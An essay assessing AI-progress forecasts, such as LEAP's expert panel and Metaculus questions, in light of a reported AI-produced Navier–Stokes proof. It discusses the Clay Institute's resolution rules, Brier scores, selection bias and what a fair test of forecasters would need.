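On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, with a version of the proof that a computer can check. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says one of OpenAI's internal systems produced the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it. In November, mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

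Hassabis was right about the problem and off by about two months on the date, although a rival company solved it. The Clay Institute's president, an obvious person to ask about these problems, was badly wrong. A reporter in 2025 could have quoted either of them in good faith.

Other groups were surprised as well. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) asks when an AI system working independently will solve one and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement, the median forecast from only 17 people was December 2035. An older Metaculus question, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), asks who will solve the next problem rather than when. In November 2025, 230 forecasters gave AI a 38% chance of solving it.

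A different average wouldn't have made LEAP's forecast much more accurate. A tenth of the experts gave at least 44.5% for 2027. Together with the figures in the table, this means the arithmetic mean was at least 10.7%, and probably around 15%. That is somewhat better than the median of 10%, but nobody who saw either number would have expected a solution within a year.

### Has the question resolved?

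The event that most people would take LEAP's question to be about has happened, but the Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have resolved the question by early December 2026. The question resolves as "yes" for the first deadline only if there are credible reports from the Clay Institute, by 31 December 2027, that AI found a solution or substantially helped.

This could matter a great deal, because the Clay Institute is slow to recognize solutions. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* is an interview with Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP. He found that the Clay Institute considers a problem solved only when at least two years have passed since a solution appeared in a qualifying publication and mathematicians generally accept it. For the one problem solved before 2025, the gap was seven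 years.

Mayland therefore gave only 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2% was a forecast about the Clay Institute's rules. Many panelists with low forecasts mentioned the same rules, while others were evidently thinking about what AI could do. LEAP's median of 10% mixes these two kinds of forecast, so it doesn't show how much of the doubt was about AI.

If the two-year rule applies, the earliest date for a solution published in September 2026 is September 2028, so the question will resolve as "no" for 2027. The median expert would then get an excellent Brier score of 0.01. A panelist who had said 90% and been right about the mathematics would get 0.81.

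The question can also be read more loosely, since it requires credible reports that someone has found a solution and doesn't mention the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *2026 Fields Medals* page links to a "Navier-Stokes Announcement" that the institute posted on 11 September, three days after OpenAI's. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI won't claim the prize, but the question doesn't require anyone to receive it. The Forecasting Research Institute would be sensible to publish two scores, one for the question as written and one for whether AI solved a problem in time.

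### What one surprise can show

If the question resolved as "yes", the 10% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.81, which is very bad. That wouldn't prove that 10% was the wrong number to give in 2025. If a perfectly calibrated panel gives ten unrelated events a 10% chance each, there is a 65% chance that at least one will happen.

The surprise is still evidence. Suppose a reader puts a 20% chance on LEAP's experts badly underestimating AI, so that things they give a 10% chance happen 40% of the time, and an 80% chance on the experts being calibrated. A "yes" is four times as likely if the experts underestimate AI, so it raises the odds that they do from 1 to 4 to even. That is a large change, but it still leaves a 50% chance that the experts are calibrated.

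Even this is too generous if people are discussing the Millennium question because its outcome was surprising. Anyone who searches through dozens of forecasts for the worst miss will find a bad one. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't double the evidence either, since the same improvement in AI probably led to both results.

The outcome also doesn't show that reporters should have quoted the boldest experts. Hassabis's statement did well, but to know whether such statements are usually reliable, we would also need to count the ones that failed, such as Elon Musk's prediction for 2025. Todd thinks that AI company leaders have been only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months has tended to take six to 18. This is a better record than their critics usually allow. But if AGI also took up to three times as long as predicted, a forecast of three years could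 become nine.

### What would a fair test need?

A fair test of a survey's forecasts would need to wait for their deadlines. Late in 2026, a question about whether something will happen by the end of 2027 can already have resolved as "yes", but it usually can't have resolved as "no". Suppose a panel gave each of ten events a 10% chance, and one has happened while the other nine are still open. Someone who looks only at settled questions will see the unlikely event that happened and none that didn't. Record scores on benchmarks have the same problem, because they can exceed a forecast early but can't fall short of it until the deadline. LEAP's misses on LiveCodeBench Pro and FrontierMath are real, but the forecasts that turn out too high will take longer to show up.

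The AI 2025 survey avoids this bias because the deadline for every question has passed. Its results are also more mixed, with some forecasts too high and others too low. This is a reason to doubt that forecasters always underestimate AI, although people who expect human-level AI early may be less likely than most to do so.

The events also have to be reasonably independent. Suppose a panel gives each of ten unrelated events a 10% chance, and four or more of them happen. The probability of that is only 1.3% if the panel is calibrated, but about 62% if the true chance of each event is 40%. We could therefore learn a lot from ten unrelated questions, but we might learn little more from ten related questions about AI benchmarks than from one. A better set would also include questions about AI's effects on employment, medicine, energy use and public opinion. Forecasts of slow change have held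 up on some of these topics. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

Finally, bold and cautious forecasters have to answer the same questions, with probabilities and deadlines, and someone has to score all their answers. LEAP is well suited to this because its organisers write the rules for resolving each question in advance, pay prizes for accuracy and plan to continue for at least three years. They also intend to check whether the most accurate forecasters on short-term questions have different views about the long term. If company leaders joined the panel, readers could directly compare their record with everyone else's.

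Even a fair test of this kind would mostly cover the next few years. A panel could predict benchmark scores perfectly and still be wrong about when machines will be able to do every job, because that also depends on how much the benchmarks leave out.
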